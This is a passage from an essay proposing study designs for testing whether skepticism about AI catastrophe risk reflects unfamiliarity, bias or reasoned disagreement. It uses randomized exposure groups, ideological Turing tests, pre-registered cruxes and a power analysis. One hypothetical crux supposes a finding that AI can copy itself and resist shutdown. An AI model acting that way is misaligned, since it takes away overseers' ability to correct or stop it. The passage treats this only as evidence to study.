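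A skeptic may have heard the case for AI risk many times without hearing a good reply to her particular objection, such as that people would notice and correct a dangerous system. Unfamiliarity could therefore still explain her skepticism. The chatbot in the conspiracy experiments answered the reasons each participant gave. A study of AI risk should likewise address the premise each skeptic rejects, and should give concerned people the best skeptical reply to the premise they rely on most.

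The exposure analysis has limits that a new study could fix. People judged their own exposure, their answers to the two questions correlated at only 0.45, and the researchers chose this analysis after the fact. They suggest measuring familiarity with the particular arguments that the AI uses. For AI risk, a short quiz could show each argument and ask whether the person has met it, what the usual reply is, and how the other side answers that reply.

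The study would randomly assign participants to at least three groups. A control group would read about an unrelated subject, a second group would spend about five hours on the best material from both sides, and a third would spend 80 hours, including calls with opponents. If unfamiliarity explains low estimates of catastrophe risk, the estimates should rise with the hours. Supporters of that explanation should say in advance how large a rise they expect.

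Longer programs also lose more people. In *Just the Facts*, about 5% of people dropped out of the conversation and 0.8% dropped out after a single message. The effect survived when the researchers counted everyone who left as unmoved. That check would be less useful in an 80-hour study. About half of the experts left the 2022 tournament, and counting half of a group as unmoved could hide a real effect. Researchers would have to pay people enough to stay, and would also have to keep collecting estimates from those who quit.

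At the end, each person would write the strongest case for the other side's view. A stricter check than the one in the eight-week exchange would pair each text with one by a real member of the other camp and have 20 judges from that camp pick the genuine one. Judges who were guessing would average about 10 correct picks and would get 15 or more only about 2% of the time. If 15 or more are correct, the writer has probably missed something the judges recognize. Participants would have to write under supervision, because a chatbot could now write a convincing version. A skeptic who passes and keeps a low estimate is not unfamiliar with the case in any useful sense, but one who fails may be, even after 80 hours.

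None of this would do much to separate bias from reasoned disagreement. To do that, participants would need to commit, before the study begins, to what evidence would change their estimates. Suppose the woman in the earlier example says her estimate would rise tenfold if an independent study found that AI can copy itself and resist shutdown, and a study then finds this. The observer thinks the chance that she would still refuse to change her estimate is 70% if she is biased, 30% if she is unfamiliar with the arguments, and 15% if she disagrees for good reasons.

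| Explanation | After 80 hours | If she then refuses to move | If she moves as she said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity | 11% | 7% | 13% |
| Bias | 47% | 78% | 25% |
| Reasoned disagreement | 42% | 15% | 62% |

These numbers are also invented, but a single crux distinguishes bias from reasoned disagreement far better than the 80 hours did. The same method would work for a concerned person who promises to halve her estimate if years pass without such a finding.

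Researchers could also test for bias without waiting for events. They could describe the method of a safety evaluation, ask participants to rate its quality, and then ask them to rate it again after showing half of them an alarming result and the other half a reassuring one. Someone who likes the method until she sees a result that goes against her view may be biased. Some loss of trust is reasonable, because a surprising result can be a sign of error, so researchers should compare the two camps. If skeptics lower their ratings after alarming results much more than concerned people do after reassuring ones, that would support the claim that skeptics are biased. If both groups lower their ratings equally, then either both are biased or neither is.

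The main obstacle would be recruiting enough participants. Suppose skeptics' estimates typically change by a factor of ten in either direction over a study, for various reasons. If 80 hours of engagement tripled estimates relative to the control group, researchers would need about 69 skeptics in each of three groups, or 207 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Testing concerned people equally would require the same number again. The exchange had 22 participants. The 69 skeptics in the longest program would spend a total of about 5,500 hours on it. The 2022 tournament attracted only 89 superforecasters, so most of the skeptics would have to be AI researchers, the people the charge is usually about.
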